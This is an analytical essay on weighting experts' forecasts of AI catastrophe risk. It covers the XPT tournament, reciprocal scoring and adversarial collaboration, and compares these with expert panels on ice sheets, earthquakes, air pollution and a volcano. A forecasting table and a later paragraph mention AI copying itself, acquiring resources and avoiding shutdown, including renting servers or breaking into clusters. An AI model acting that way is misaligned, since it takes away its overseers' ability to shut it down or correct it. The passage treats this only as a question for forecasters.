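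*The effect of the number of seed variables* (Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of the weights on held-out seed questions. The results are evidence that the weights don't just reflect luck on a few questions. But the held-out questions came from the same list as the ones that set the weights. If a whole list leans towards questions about capability, the extrapolator will do well on both parts of every split.

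Publishing the equally weighted estimate next to the weighted one takes almost no extra work. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to a client using equal weights, as long as the equally weighted pool is acceptably calibrated. In the example, a reader who saw 4.95% next to 2.75% would know that the seed questions had nearly doubled the estimate. The reader could then ask what those questions were about, but couldn't tell from the comparison which figure was better.

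The organisers would have to publish the seeds to answer the reader's question. Hanea and Nane recommend that every study do this. They also recommend stating whether each seed was a prediction or about the past, and how close it was to the target. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns in its guidance that scores can have low validity when the seeds are unrepresentative, and tells analysts to mention such weaknesses. The organisers of an AI panel might note, for example, that eight of ten seeds were about benchmarks and none were about how governments respond to accidents.

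Together these measures would make the list hard to rig and expose many honest mistakes. It would still be hard to make the list neutral, because no list can be called balanced until someone decides which topics bear on the risk and how much.

Suppose an analyst calculates weights separately for each block and gives the capability block a share b of the final result. In the example,

pooled risk = 4.95% × b + 0.55% × (1 − b).

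Equal shares give 2.75%, and a share of 80% for capability gives about 4.1%. The extrapolator would argue for a large b because danger depends mainly on what the systems can do. The generalist would argue for a small one because societies have usually had time to adapt to new technology. Each would be repeating the reasons for their original estimate. The organisers could ask all the panellists for a value of b and average the answers, but then everyone would have equal influence over the number that decides the weights.

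## Whether near-term accuracy says anything about catastrophe

Even if every panellist accepted the seed list, the scores would only show who answered those questions well. To turn the scores into weights, the organisers also have to assume that those who did better on the seeds will be more accurate on the target question. That assumption is much easier to justify when both are measurements of the same kind, such as the toxicity of two similar chemicals, than when the seeds are benchmark scores six months away and the target is whether humanity survives the century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends scoring forecasters on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, since nobody can yet score them on human-level AI. But it describes extending track-record weights to long-range questions as an open problem.

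### The XPT test

The most direct evidence comes from the XPT, whose participants forecast short-run events as well as disasters by 2100. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 short-run questions that had resolved, then compared each quarter's median estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Likewise, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about benchmarks than other respondents.

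So neither side in the dispute over AI can claim the better forecasters, but performance weighting could still change a panel's estimate. Suppose five panellists put the risk at 0.1% and five at 20%, and their scores are unrelated to their views. Equal weighting gives an estimate of about 10%. If the top scorer gets all the weight, as often happens, the estimate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, so performance weighting adds only noise.

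The result also doesn't show that short-run accuracy is irrelevant. The institute compared forecasters' accuracy with their estimates of the risk, because it can't yet check whether those estimates are right. Suppose the best estimate anyone could make from today's evidence is 3%. In the least accurate quarter, half the forecasters say almost 0% and half say 6%, while everyone in the most accurate quarter says 3%. Both quarters average about 3%, so accuracy doesn't correlate with the size of the estimate, even though the most accurate forecasters gave better estimates. An analyst could check whether estimates get closer together as accuracy rises, although accurate forecasters might also agree because they share a mistake.

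The scores were noisy too. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) models tournaments mathematically and finds that even 100 questions are too few to separate skill from luck reliably. For example, if every question is a coin flip, one forecaster might correctly give each outcome a 50% chance while another is off by ten percentage points every time, in a random direction. The worse forecaster still gets the better Brier score about one time in seven over 100 questions, and nearly one time in three over 38.

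Few of the 38 questions were about AI, and the answers to those few weren't independent. The overall score also combined them with the climate questions, on which optimism made forecasts less accurate. Someone who expected rapid progress everywhere would have scored better on the AI benchmarks but worse on hydrogen. If such people also worry more about AI, the overall score could hide a link between accuracy on AI and views on AI risk.

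XPT participants were a select group, which makes any correlation between accuracy and risk estimates harder to detect. Suppose forecasting skill and risk estimates correlate at 0.3 in the general public, skill varies half as much among participants, and luck accounts for half the variation in participants' accuracy scores. The expected correlation between those scores and risk estimates is then 0.11, and a study of 169 people would find it statistically significant less than a third of the time. But an AI risk panel would recruit from the same select group, so its organisers would have the same weak correlation and far fewer people.

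The near-zero correlations are less surprising given how much participants agreed about the near future. A comment under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the tournament's report as finding surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least concerned about AI. Two people who give the same answers get the same score, even if they disagree about 2100. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome won't embarrass them soon. But someone who expects abrupt change would also agree with everyone about the near future and disagree about the far future, so the pattern fits both explanations.

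### Predicting other people's forecasts

The XPT's organisers used another method to score forecasts for years after 2030. They asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain the reasoning behind this method, which they call reciprocal scoring. In their version, organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median. If the teams can't collude and everyone thinks carefully, a forecaster's best guess about the other team's conclusion is her own best guess about the truth. She also gets feedback within days instead of decades. They trace the idea to Keynes's beauty contest, in which people win by picking the faces others will pick. They advise trusting such measures only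 where they prove useful, for instance at predicting real outcomes.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that in both groups the people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The table shows median estimates for AI risks by 2100.

| Group | Catastrophe: everyone | Catastrophe: best-scoring fifth | Extinction: everyone | Extinction: best-scoring fifth |
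| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0.24% |

Keeping only the best-scoring fifth of the experts would cut their median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of about twelve, to 0.24%, which is below the median for all superforecasters. But that fifth was five people, so the median is one person's answer.

There are good reasons to doubt that the lower estimates are more accurate. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups did about equally well at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

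Someone could also score well by assuming that others think as she does, if her view is common. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it, as they would if they made this assumption. If organisers measure errors in percentage points, the assumption also lowers the scores of people with high estimates more than those of people with low ones. When the median is 0.4%, a guess of 10% is off by 9.6 points, while a guess of 0.001% is off by about 0.4.

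Hadshar says there is evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate over short periods, but it is unclear whether this extends to long ones. People who predict opinion well also don't always hold distinctive views. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers capable of subjective experience, tested about 50 correlations between participants' beliefs and their skill at predicting their peers' answers. Four met the conventional threshold for statistical significance, when chance alone would produce two or three, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But the skill measure used only two questions, so it could easily have missed a modest link.

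Some forecasters with strong records also give higher estimates than the XPT's superforecasters. Another comment under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* names the forecasting group Samotsvety and the site Metaculus as examples, though the commenter concedes the sample is tiny and may reflect community ties. Hadshar lists a Metaculus forecast of about 4% for an AI failure that cuts the human population by more than a tenth by 2100, nearly twice the superforecasters' 2.13%.

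### Looking for better questions

Perhaps the XPT asked the wrong short-run questions. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people to look for better ones. Lohn took the estimates of the "skeptics" and the "concerned" group from this study. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

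The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the probability of existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the growing policy response to AI, not the skeptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

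Participants and staff proposed about 250 ideas for informative questions, nearly all resolving by 2030. Participants forecast the most promising ones and said what risk they would give if the answer were "yes". The researchers then calculated the risk implied by a "no". Each figure below is a separate median, so the figures in a row aren't exactly consistent with each other.

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned, skeptics | Concerned group's risk if yes, if no | Skeptics' risk if yes, if no |
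| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
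| XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |

The first question, about evaluations by METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation, was the best for bringing the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. If the answer were yes, the median skeptic would raise her estimate tenfold, but only to 1%.

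Some topics that organisers might choose for seed questions did worse. The median participant in each group wouldn't have changed her estimate after learning about economic growth, or about whether AI had written several top-ten apps and academic review articles. AI's results in mathematics surprised almost everyone in 2026, but both groups had expected such news to change their estimates little. If those results count as a yes, the question would also favour the skeptics by two to one, because the skeptics had thought a yes more likely.

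Each group most wanted to know whether people like themselves would change their minds. That would make a poor seed question, as would the LEAP question about how the panel would describe AI progress.

Near-term questions could close more than 5% of the gap. The researchers didn't ask how the answers to several questions together would change people's minds. If ten questions each removed 5% of the remaining gap, they would close 40% of it, though real questions would overlap. There may also be better questions that nobody proposed. The skeptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to move, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher.

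Ambiguous wording may have hidden some potential for agreement. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether "avoiding shutdown" meant that an AI could rent servers from several companies and restart its copies, or that it could break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. If the answer turned out to be yes, a skeptic who had pictured the first would hardly worry, while a concerned expert who had pictured the second would worry a lot.

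### How a seed can move the pool

The 5% figure measures how far participants expect to change their own minds. Performance weighting changes how much weight the organisers give each group, which can have a much larger effect. Suppose an official starts with equal trust in the two groups and updates that trust on the result, as in the earlier XPT example. If evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the concerned group gets 96% of the weight, because it gave this finding a 25% chance and the skeptics gave it 1%. The pooled risk is then 24%, compared with 13% under equal weights. If evaluators don't find this, the skeptics get 57% of the weight and the pooled risk is 9.9%, compared with 11.4% under equal weights.

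The jump to 24% makes sense if each group's forecasts all come from a single view of AI, so that a bad miss on self-copying discredits the whole view. It makes less sense if the skeptics could be wrong about self-copying and still be right that killing everyone is very hard, or that governments would respond in time. We can't tell from the seed's answer which of these is true. The skeptics evidently think one of their views can be wrong without undermining the others, since they would still put the risk at only 1%.

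Much of the dispute also concerns events long after 2030. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The organisers can't learn much about what happens between those dates from seed questions about the next few benchmarks.

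### Equal weights or more patience

One response is to weight the experts equally, or not to pool their judgments at all. If the scores contain no information about who judges catastrophe well, unequal weights make the estimate less stable and make it look more scientific than it is.

Another option is to wait for better questions. A weak link on one list of 38 questions doesn't show that every list would have an equally weak link, and people may have some skill at forecasting further ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Philip Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple base rates on some types of question even 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate than over two years or less. An organiser who has to report this year could use equal weights now and keep scoring the panel.

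The analyst could also shrink the weights toward equality. In the earlier example with ten capability seeds, the trend extrapolator got about 99 times the generalist's weight, and the pooled risk was 4.95%. Raising that ratio to the power of 0.1 reduces it to about 1.6 to one and lowers the pooled risk to 3.3%. A power of 0.5 would give a pooled risk of 4.6%, and a power of zero would give equal weights. This is a sensible way to express doubt about whether seed performance carries over, but nobody has the data to choose between 0.1 and 0.5.

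### What the 2030 questions could add

More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. A yes would therefore favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. Others cover US spending on computer research, labour-force participation in OECD countries, software and information services as a share of US GDP, and the cost of green hydrogen.

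Forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 will hardly help show which group is better at predicting catastrophe. Superforecasters put the chance at 0.01% and AI experts put it at 0.35%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the likelihood ratio will favour the superforecasters by about 1.003 to one.

The institute plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and eventually 2050. The case for weighting depends first on whether the same people do well each time. If people in the top quarter on the first 38 questions are no more likely than anyone else to be in the top quarter in 2030, there is little reason to expect their advantage to last until 2100. Repeated success would be most convincing if it held within each group, and on climate as well as AI. Otherwise, someone who always expects rapid change could do well on AI twice without being a good judge of anything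 else.

Organisers can next check whether the consistently accurate forecasters agree about long-run risk. If their estimates clustered around, say, 2% while everyone else's were scattered, organisers would have some reason to lean towards 2%. A difference between the two groups' medians would be weaker evidence, because one or two shared surprises could produce it.

Organisers would still have to extrapolate from forecasts eight years ahead to one 78 years ahead, and from indicators that change every year to an event that has never happened. The institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if it is mostly right about 2030. Accuracy on the 2050 questions would be a better guide, but the concerned group's median forecast was that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future five years before those questions can be scored.

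## How disputed weights were received in other policy fields

People in other fields have had to decide what to do with weighted estimates long before anyone could check them. The best-documented dispute is about how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will raise sea levels, and Cooke took part in it.

### The first weighted estimate of ice loss

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm this century. The projection left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because models couldn't yet simulate them. Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, tried to fill the gap by asking 26 specialists, of whom 14 answered in 2010 and 13 answered again in 2012. Each expert gave a median and a 90% range for how fast each ice sheet would be raising the sea in 2100.

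The weights came from the classical model, with only four seed questions. Bamber and Aspinall wrote that more would have been desirable. With fewer seeds, the formula penalizes the same proportion of misses less. If two of the four true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, one above and one below, and the other two fall inside, one on each side of her median, she still scores 0.25 for accuracy, out of a possible 0.84. With sixteen seeds and the same proportions, she would score about 0.001.

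The weighted pool gave a median of 29 cm of sea-level rise from the ice sheets between 2010 and 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. Adding glaciers and the expansion of warming water gave a total of 33 to 132 cm.

The study's supplement also reported results with equal weights and with weights based on the experts' self-ratings. *Quantifying uncertainty on thin ice*, an article in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, notes that those two sets of results were similar, while performance weights gave narrower ranges.

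On one question, the weights changed the answer as well as the range. Bamber and Aspinall asked experts whether the recent loss of ice was a long-term trend or natural variability. With equal weights, the pooled probability of a long-term trend was about 60% in both surveys. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. On a 2018 panel, 18 of 22 experts attributed Greenland's accelerating loss largely or entirely to outside causes such as warming, though they were evenly split on West Antarctica. For Greenland, the equally weighted answer was therefore closer to what most of the later panel believed, though that doesn't prove it was right.

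### The Dutch critique and the reply

Two Dutch researchers, one of them at the national weather institute, reanalysed the answers in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (de Vries and van de Wal, 2015). They objected that the weighted average hid wide disagreement among the experts about the worst case. For both Antarctic ice sheets, the weighted 95th percentile was far above what most of the experts had said, because a few experts with very high estimates also happened to have high weights.

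They also objected to a step unrelated to the weights. To add up the estimates for the three ice sheets, an analyst has to turn each set of three quantiles into a full probability curve. Bamber and Aspinall used a log-normal curve, which has a lowest possible value, and nobody had asked the experts what that value should be. Because of the curve's shape, changing that value moves the top end a long way.

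| Analysis of the same experts' answers | Median, 2010–2100 | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance weights, as published in 2013 | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| Performance weights, curve fitted exactly to the three quantiles | 29 cm | 117 cm |
| Performance weights, minimum set at −3 mm a year for each ice sheet | – | 70 cm |
| De Vries and van de Wal's method, all experts equal | 35 cm | 53 cm |

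De Vries and van de Wal preferred the last row, and gave a range of 38 to 77 cm around the 53 cm to show how much the experts disagreed. For someone designing a sea wall, the difference between 53 and 84 cm is large. But their method both treated the experts equally and combined their answers differently from the usual equally weighted pool. Since the usual pool mostly gave wider ranges than performance weights did, equal treatment alone probably doesn't explain why the top end fell.

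Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) began their reply, *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, by correcting a factual error. De Vries and van de Wal had written that the weights depended partly on the experts' ratings of themselves. The questionnaire collected such ratings, but the published estimate didn't use them. The self-weighted results in the supplement may have caused the confusion.

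They mainly argued that the Dutch method amounts to averaging the experts' quantiles, which tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 20 cm and another's is 80 to 100 cm. Averaging their quantiles gives 40 to 60 cm, where neither expert expects the answer to be. Averaging their whole distributions gives a range from just above 0 to just under 100 cm. When Bamber and colleagues tested quantile averaging on the seed questions of 33 panels, its accuracy fell below 0.05 in 18 of them and below 0.001 in nine.

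That is a strong case against quantile averaging, but it only indirectly tests what de Vries and van de Wal did. The algebra in the reply covers fitting a single number to all the experts' answers. De Vries and van de Wal fitted a curve to the ranked answers and drew repeatedly from it, which preserves the spread between experts. Their main estimate also behaved more like a median than an average, moving only from 53 to 52 cm when they removed the highest and lowest answers. The estimate could still be too narrow, because it approximates the middle of the experts' answers at each percentile.

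The reply did less to answer the complaint about a few influential experts. Bamber and colleagues explained that performance weighting is supposed to emphasise people who have shown they can judge uncertainty. Four seed questions provide little evidence of that ability. Bamber and colleagues also said that their software hadn't required them to choose a minimum for the curve fitting, and accepted that other choices were possible.

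### The second panel and its cut-off

The next panel addressed several of these weaknesses. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) drew on two-day workshops in early 2018, with 13 experts in Washington and 9 near London. The experts answered sixteen seed questions. They also judged how strongly different processes were linked, for example how likely Greenland's surface melting was to be extreme if its glaciers were also discharging an extreme amount of ice. In 2013 the analysts had assumed those links themselves.

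The experts discussed the target questions together and then answered in private. On the second day they saw provisional results under both equal and performance weights and could revise their answers, but few did. The study's supplement, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement*, reports that the analysts left out two experts who had misunderstood definitions or baseline figures, leaving 20.

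The usual procedure would have set the cut-off at an accuracy of 0.399, giving all the weight to two people from the Washington workshop and none to any European. The team instead gave weight to everyone who scored above 0.01, which included six experts from Washington and two from London. The two Europeans together got 12% of the weight, while the top two Americans still had 58%.

Using eight experts instead of two lowered the pool's combined score on the seed questions only slightly, from 0.491 to 0.480. The inventor of the method and his colleagues accepted this loss of about 2% to get a more representative panel. They don't appear to have fixed the cut-off before seeing the scores, which a reader could object to, but they explained their reason and published enough for others to compare the alternatives.

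The supplement also shows how much the weights mattered. The figures below are for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 if the world warms by 5 °C. They exclude the roughly 8 cm that would come from ice loss continuing at its recent rate.

| Who counts, and how | Ice-sheet processes | Median | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight experts, performance weights | Linked | 43 cm | 170 cm |
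| The same eight, equal weights | Linked | 46 cm | 179 cm |
| Top two experts, performance weights | Independent | 51 cm | 130 cm |
| All 20 experts, equal weights | Independent | 81 cm | 177 cm |

Among the eight experts, the exact weights made hardly any difference. Which experts were included mattered much more. The median was 81 cm with all 20 experts and 51 cm with the top two. Performance weighting lowered the estimate here, but the complaint in 2013 was that it raised the worst case, so the method doesn't seem to make estimates consistently more alarming or more reassuring.

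The two workshops provided a useful check because different people answered the same questions. With optimised weights in each, the same scenario had a median of 48 cm and a 95th percentile of 157 cm in Washington, compared with 42 cm and 198 cm near London. When the team removed each expert and each seed in turn, the pool's accuracy stayed between 0.29 and 0.66, which the team described as very robust. That is only partly reassuring, because the later test that set weights from only 13 of the 16 seeds produced very different weights for most of the influential experts.

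The published median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise, including the recent rate of ice loss, was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. Bamber and colleagues concluded that planners should consider a total rise of more than 2 metres by 2100. Their "likely" range for the ice sheets reached 94 cm when matched to the IPCC's 2013 scenario for very high emissions, compared with 35 cm for the IPCC's own range.

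### What the IPCC did with it

Cooke thought the IPCC's procedure was partly to blame for the gap. In *Resources* he argued that people trying to reach a consensus will concentrate on "likely" outcomes, because unlikely ones are harder to agree on. Risk managers need the whole distribution. Under 5 °C of warming, the weighted pool's 90% range for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2300 ran from a fall of 9 cm to a rise of 9.7 metres, and he thought planners should see both ends.

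The IPCC accepted the weighted estimate in its next report, but not as its main projection. *AR6 WGI Chapter 09* (2021) based its "likely" range on processes it could project with at least medium confidence. It used the 2019 panel's results as a separate "sensitivity case", alongside results from a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight.

| Basis for the ice sheets, very high emissions | Total sea-level rise by 2100 | Range (17th–83rd percentile or "likely") |
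| --- | --- | --- |
| Processes with at least medium confidence | 0.77 m | 0.63–1.01 m |
| Model with collapsing ice cliffs | 0.99 m | 0.82–1.19 m |
| 2019 expert panel | 1.01 m | 0.70–1.61 m |

The label "low confidence" applied to the ice-sheet processes that the panel and the cliff model were meant to capture, not to Cooke's weights. The IPCC declined to give a "very likely" range because those processes could add substantially to the total. In a figure comparing the projections, the IPCC shaded the expert panel's results more lightly and described the spread between methods as deep uncertainty. It also used the panel's results to estimate when sea level would pass particular heights.

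This was a sensible compromise, and close to what Morgan and Keith had recommended for cases where experts disagree about the underlying science. A coastal engineer who can tolerate some flooding can use the first row, while someone siting a power station can use the third. Nobody had to accept that one panel's weights were correct. But a reader who looks only at the headline range won't see the weighted estimate.

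### The earthquake expert who moved the mean

Equal weighting has also caused expensive disputes. In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the nuclear industry each sponsored a large study of earthquake hazard at plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did the regulator's study, and the Electric Power Research Institute did the industry's. The two studies' median estimates were often fairly close, but Livermore's means were much higher.

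Much of the difference came from one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, known as Expert 5, whose model predicted much stronger shaking than his colleagues' models. Even with equal weights, one very high estimate can pull a mean far above the median.

Plant owners had good reason to care, because a higher hazard estimate could mean expensive analysis or stronger equipment. But that expense was not evidence that Expert 5 was wrong. His estimate was the most valuable on the panel if the other experts had all missed something about eastern earthquakes.

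Livermore consulted its experts again in the early 1990s, and its revised estimates were much closer to the industry's. The regulator, the US Department of Energy and the industry's institute also sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Budnitz, to work out how such studies should handle disagreement. In its 1997 guidance, the committee attributed much of the trouble to procedure rather than earthquake science.

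SSHAC's solution was to ask the experts to represent the scientific community's views instead of their own. A facilitator makes them explain and challenge unusual results before anyone combines the answers. Equal weights are the natural choice if this works, but the facilitator may choose unequal ones. If one of five panellists holds a view that hardly anyone else in the field shares, giving that view a fifth of the weight would misrepresent the field.

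Under performance weighting, the organisers could instead have asked all five experts to predict recordings from recent earthquakes and weighted Expert 5 by his accuracy. That might have removed him from the estimate or given him most of the weight. SSHAC's approach relies more on a facilitator's judgement, which is harder to reproduce than a formula, but it lets outlying experts explain their views before they lose influence.

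Nuclear regulators in Europe adopted performance weighting for studies of what would happen after a reactor accident. Cooke told Nane and Hanea that the 1975 US reactor study published its experts' raw answers but chose its final distributions in a way that was hard to follow. The next round of studies recorded the experts' reasoning and used equal weights, and the European work in the 1990s added performance scores.

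According to the 2019 study's supplement, the European Commission required two elicitations before it would accept the method. They used the same protocol but were run by different teams that each recruited their own experts. The results were similar. Repeating an elicitation this way tests whether the answer depends on who organised the panel, which removing one seed or one expert can't do, but few projects can afford it.

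### One answer or twelve on air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) avoided having to weight experts by not pooling their estimates. In 2006 it published an elicitation about fine particles, the tiny specks in smoke and exhaust that can get deep into the lungs. Twelve experts estimated how much the death rate would fall if long-term exposure fell by a small amount. Ten were at least 90% sure that the particles cause early deaths, and the other two put the probability at 70% and 35%.

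The agency then calculated the health benefits of its new air-quality standard separately for each expert. The benefits ranged from roughly $9 billion to $75 billion a year, compared with costs of about $5 billion. Because even the lowest estimate exceeded the costs, no weighting of the experts could have made the costs exceed the benefits.

The EPA was also under less pressure than many regulators to pick one number, because US law doesn't let it consider costs when it sets these standards. A regulator that had to choose the most cost-effective limit would have found twelve sets of results harder to use, since each set might have implied a different limit.

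Jouni Tuomisto and colleagues took the other approach in a 2008 study. They asked six European experts about the same kind of deaths, along with twelve seed questions whose answers became available before the analysis. The experts' scores differed substantially. The equally weighted pool performed acceptably on the seed questions, and the performance-weighted pool did better. Cooke told Nane and Hanea that this work, which John Evans led, was a very important step into public health.

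The two studies don't show which approach is more useful to a regulator, because their experts and uses differed. The European study provides one distribution and a test of how well it performed, while the American study shows whose opinion would have to be wrong for the policy to fail. An agency could publish both the weighted pool and each expert's own result.

### Weights during a volcanic crisis

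Montserrat is the clearest case of officials receiving performance-weighted advice while events were still unfolding. The Soufrière Hills volcano on this British territory in the Caribbean began erupting in 1995. It destroyed the capital, Plymouth, and killed 19 people in June 1997. The authorities had to decide where people could live and work, and they relied on scientists to tell them how likely various dangers were. Aspinall used Cooke's performance-weighting method to combine the scientists' judgements.

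Waiting for agreement was risky here, since people might be in danger while the scientists argued. A method with fixed rules could quickly turn their disagreement into probabilities. It also let both cautious and less worried scientists record their views without having to win an argument in the meeting.

The 2019 study's supplement describes more than seventy repeat elicitations over 14 years. The team used the same method and asked about the same quantities as conditions changed, while some of the experts joined or left. The supplement reports that performance was consistently good enough for assessing volcanic hazards. Aspinall was on the team that wrote the supplement, so this isn't an independent assessment.

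On Montserrat, people could also compare advice with events sooner than in the other cases. If the scientists gave a large collapse of the lava dome a 20% chance within a year, they knew at the end of the year whether it had happened. One result wouldn't show whether 20% was right, but after many such forecasts a consistent bias would start to show. Officials could gain or lose trust in the process over several years instead of having to accept it based on tests from other fields.

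### What went with acceptance

These are only a few well-known cases, and they differ in too many ways to show what causes people to accept weights. But they suggest some things an organiser of an AI panel should consider.

One factor is whether people agree on the rules before they know who will benefit. On Montserrat the scientists used the same procedure repeatedly, so nobody could know at the start whom it would favour on later questions. The Livermore study shows how hard it is to settle the rules afterwards. Once everyone knew that Expert 5 was raising the mean, any decision to keep him or reduce his influence would have looked like a decision about the result.

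Independent repetition also seems to help. The 2013 ice-sheet study surveyed the same people twice, so the correlation of 0.988 between the two sets of results mainly showed that they hadn't changed their minds. The Brussels test and the two 2018 workshops used different people, so their agreement gives a sceptic who thinks the organisers picked a convenient panel much more reason to be persuaded.

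The 2019 team also involved likely users early. Members of the New York City Panel on Climate Change, which advises the city on flooding and other risks, helped plan the study and reviewed the elicitation plan. Officials who have seen the questions and the method beforehand are probably less likely to be surprised by the results, though there is no comparison case to test this.

Anonymity may have made low scores easier to accept. The 2019 supplement names the experts and publishes their scores, but labels each score with an expert number instead of a name. Readers can see that one expert scored about 0.00000001 for accuracy, but not which expert it was.

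How people react to an estimate also depends on how much they could lose because of it. The argument over Expert 5 mattered because the mean could affect spending at nuclear plants. The IPCC could include the ice-sheet panel's result more easily because it published that result next to its main range and left each government to decide what to build. An AI panel that informs a public report would probably meet less resistance than one whose estimate automatically triggers a ban.

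### Why AI would be harder

In all these cases, people broadly agreed on what kind of expert to invite. The 2019 team looked for active ice-sheet researchers, judged mainly by their recent publications and involvement in research projects. Some good candidates were missing, including five who declined, but nobody proposed replacing half the panel with generalists who had forecast elections well. Someone would immediately propose a similar change to an AI panel. Machine-learning researchers could object to losing influence to superforecasters with no experience training models, and the superforecasters could reply that this experience has not made the researchers good at forecasting.

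The compromise over the 0.01 cut-off would also be harder to copy in AI. Including the European experts changed the ice-sheet estimate only a little, because the two workshops mostly agreed. In the XPT, the median domain expert's estimate of extinction risk was eight times the median superforecaster's. With a gap that large, relaxing the cut-off to include a second group could change the estimate several-fold, and the organisers would be choosing the estimate when they chose the panel.

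Experts' funding is another problem. In the earthquake dispute, the regulator and the industry could each pay for a study and compare the two. In AI, the companies facing regulation employ many of the people who know the systems best, and experts at safety organisations may depend on donors who are worried about catastrophe.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe would also get much weaker feedback than ice-sheet forecasts. Tide gauges and satellites will gradually show, before 2100, whether the ice-sheet experts' estimates were too high or too low. An expert who got no weight in 2019 could use the measurements in 2040 to argue for more influence on the next panel. There may be no such record for AI catastrophe, partly because nobody would be left to update the weights if it caused human extinction.

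Acting on the forecast can also change what happens. Evacuating part of Montserrat protected people but did not affect the volcano, so the scientists could still compare their eruption forecasts with what it did. If governments restrict AI because a panel gives a high estimate, and no catastrophe follows, the outcome alone won't show which experts deserved the weight, because those who gave high estimates can say the restrictions worked and those who gave low ones can say the danger was never there.
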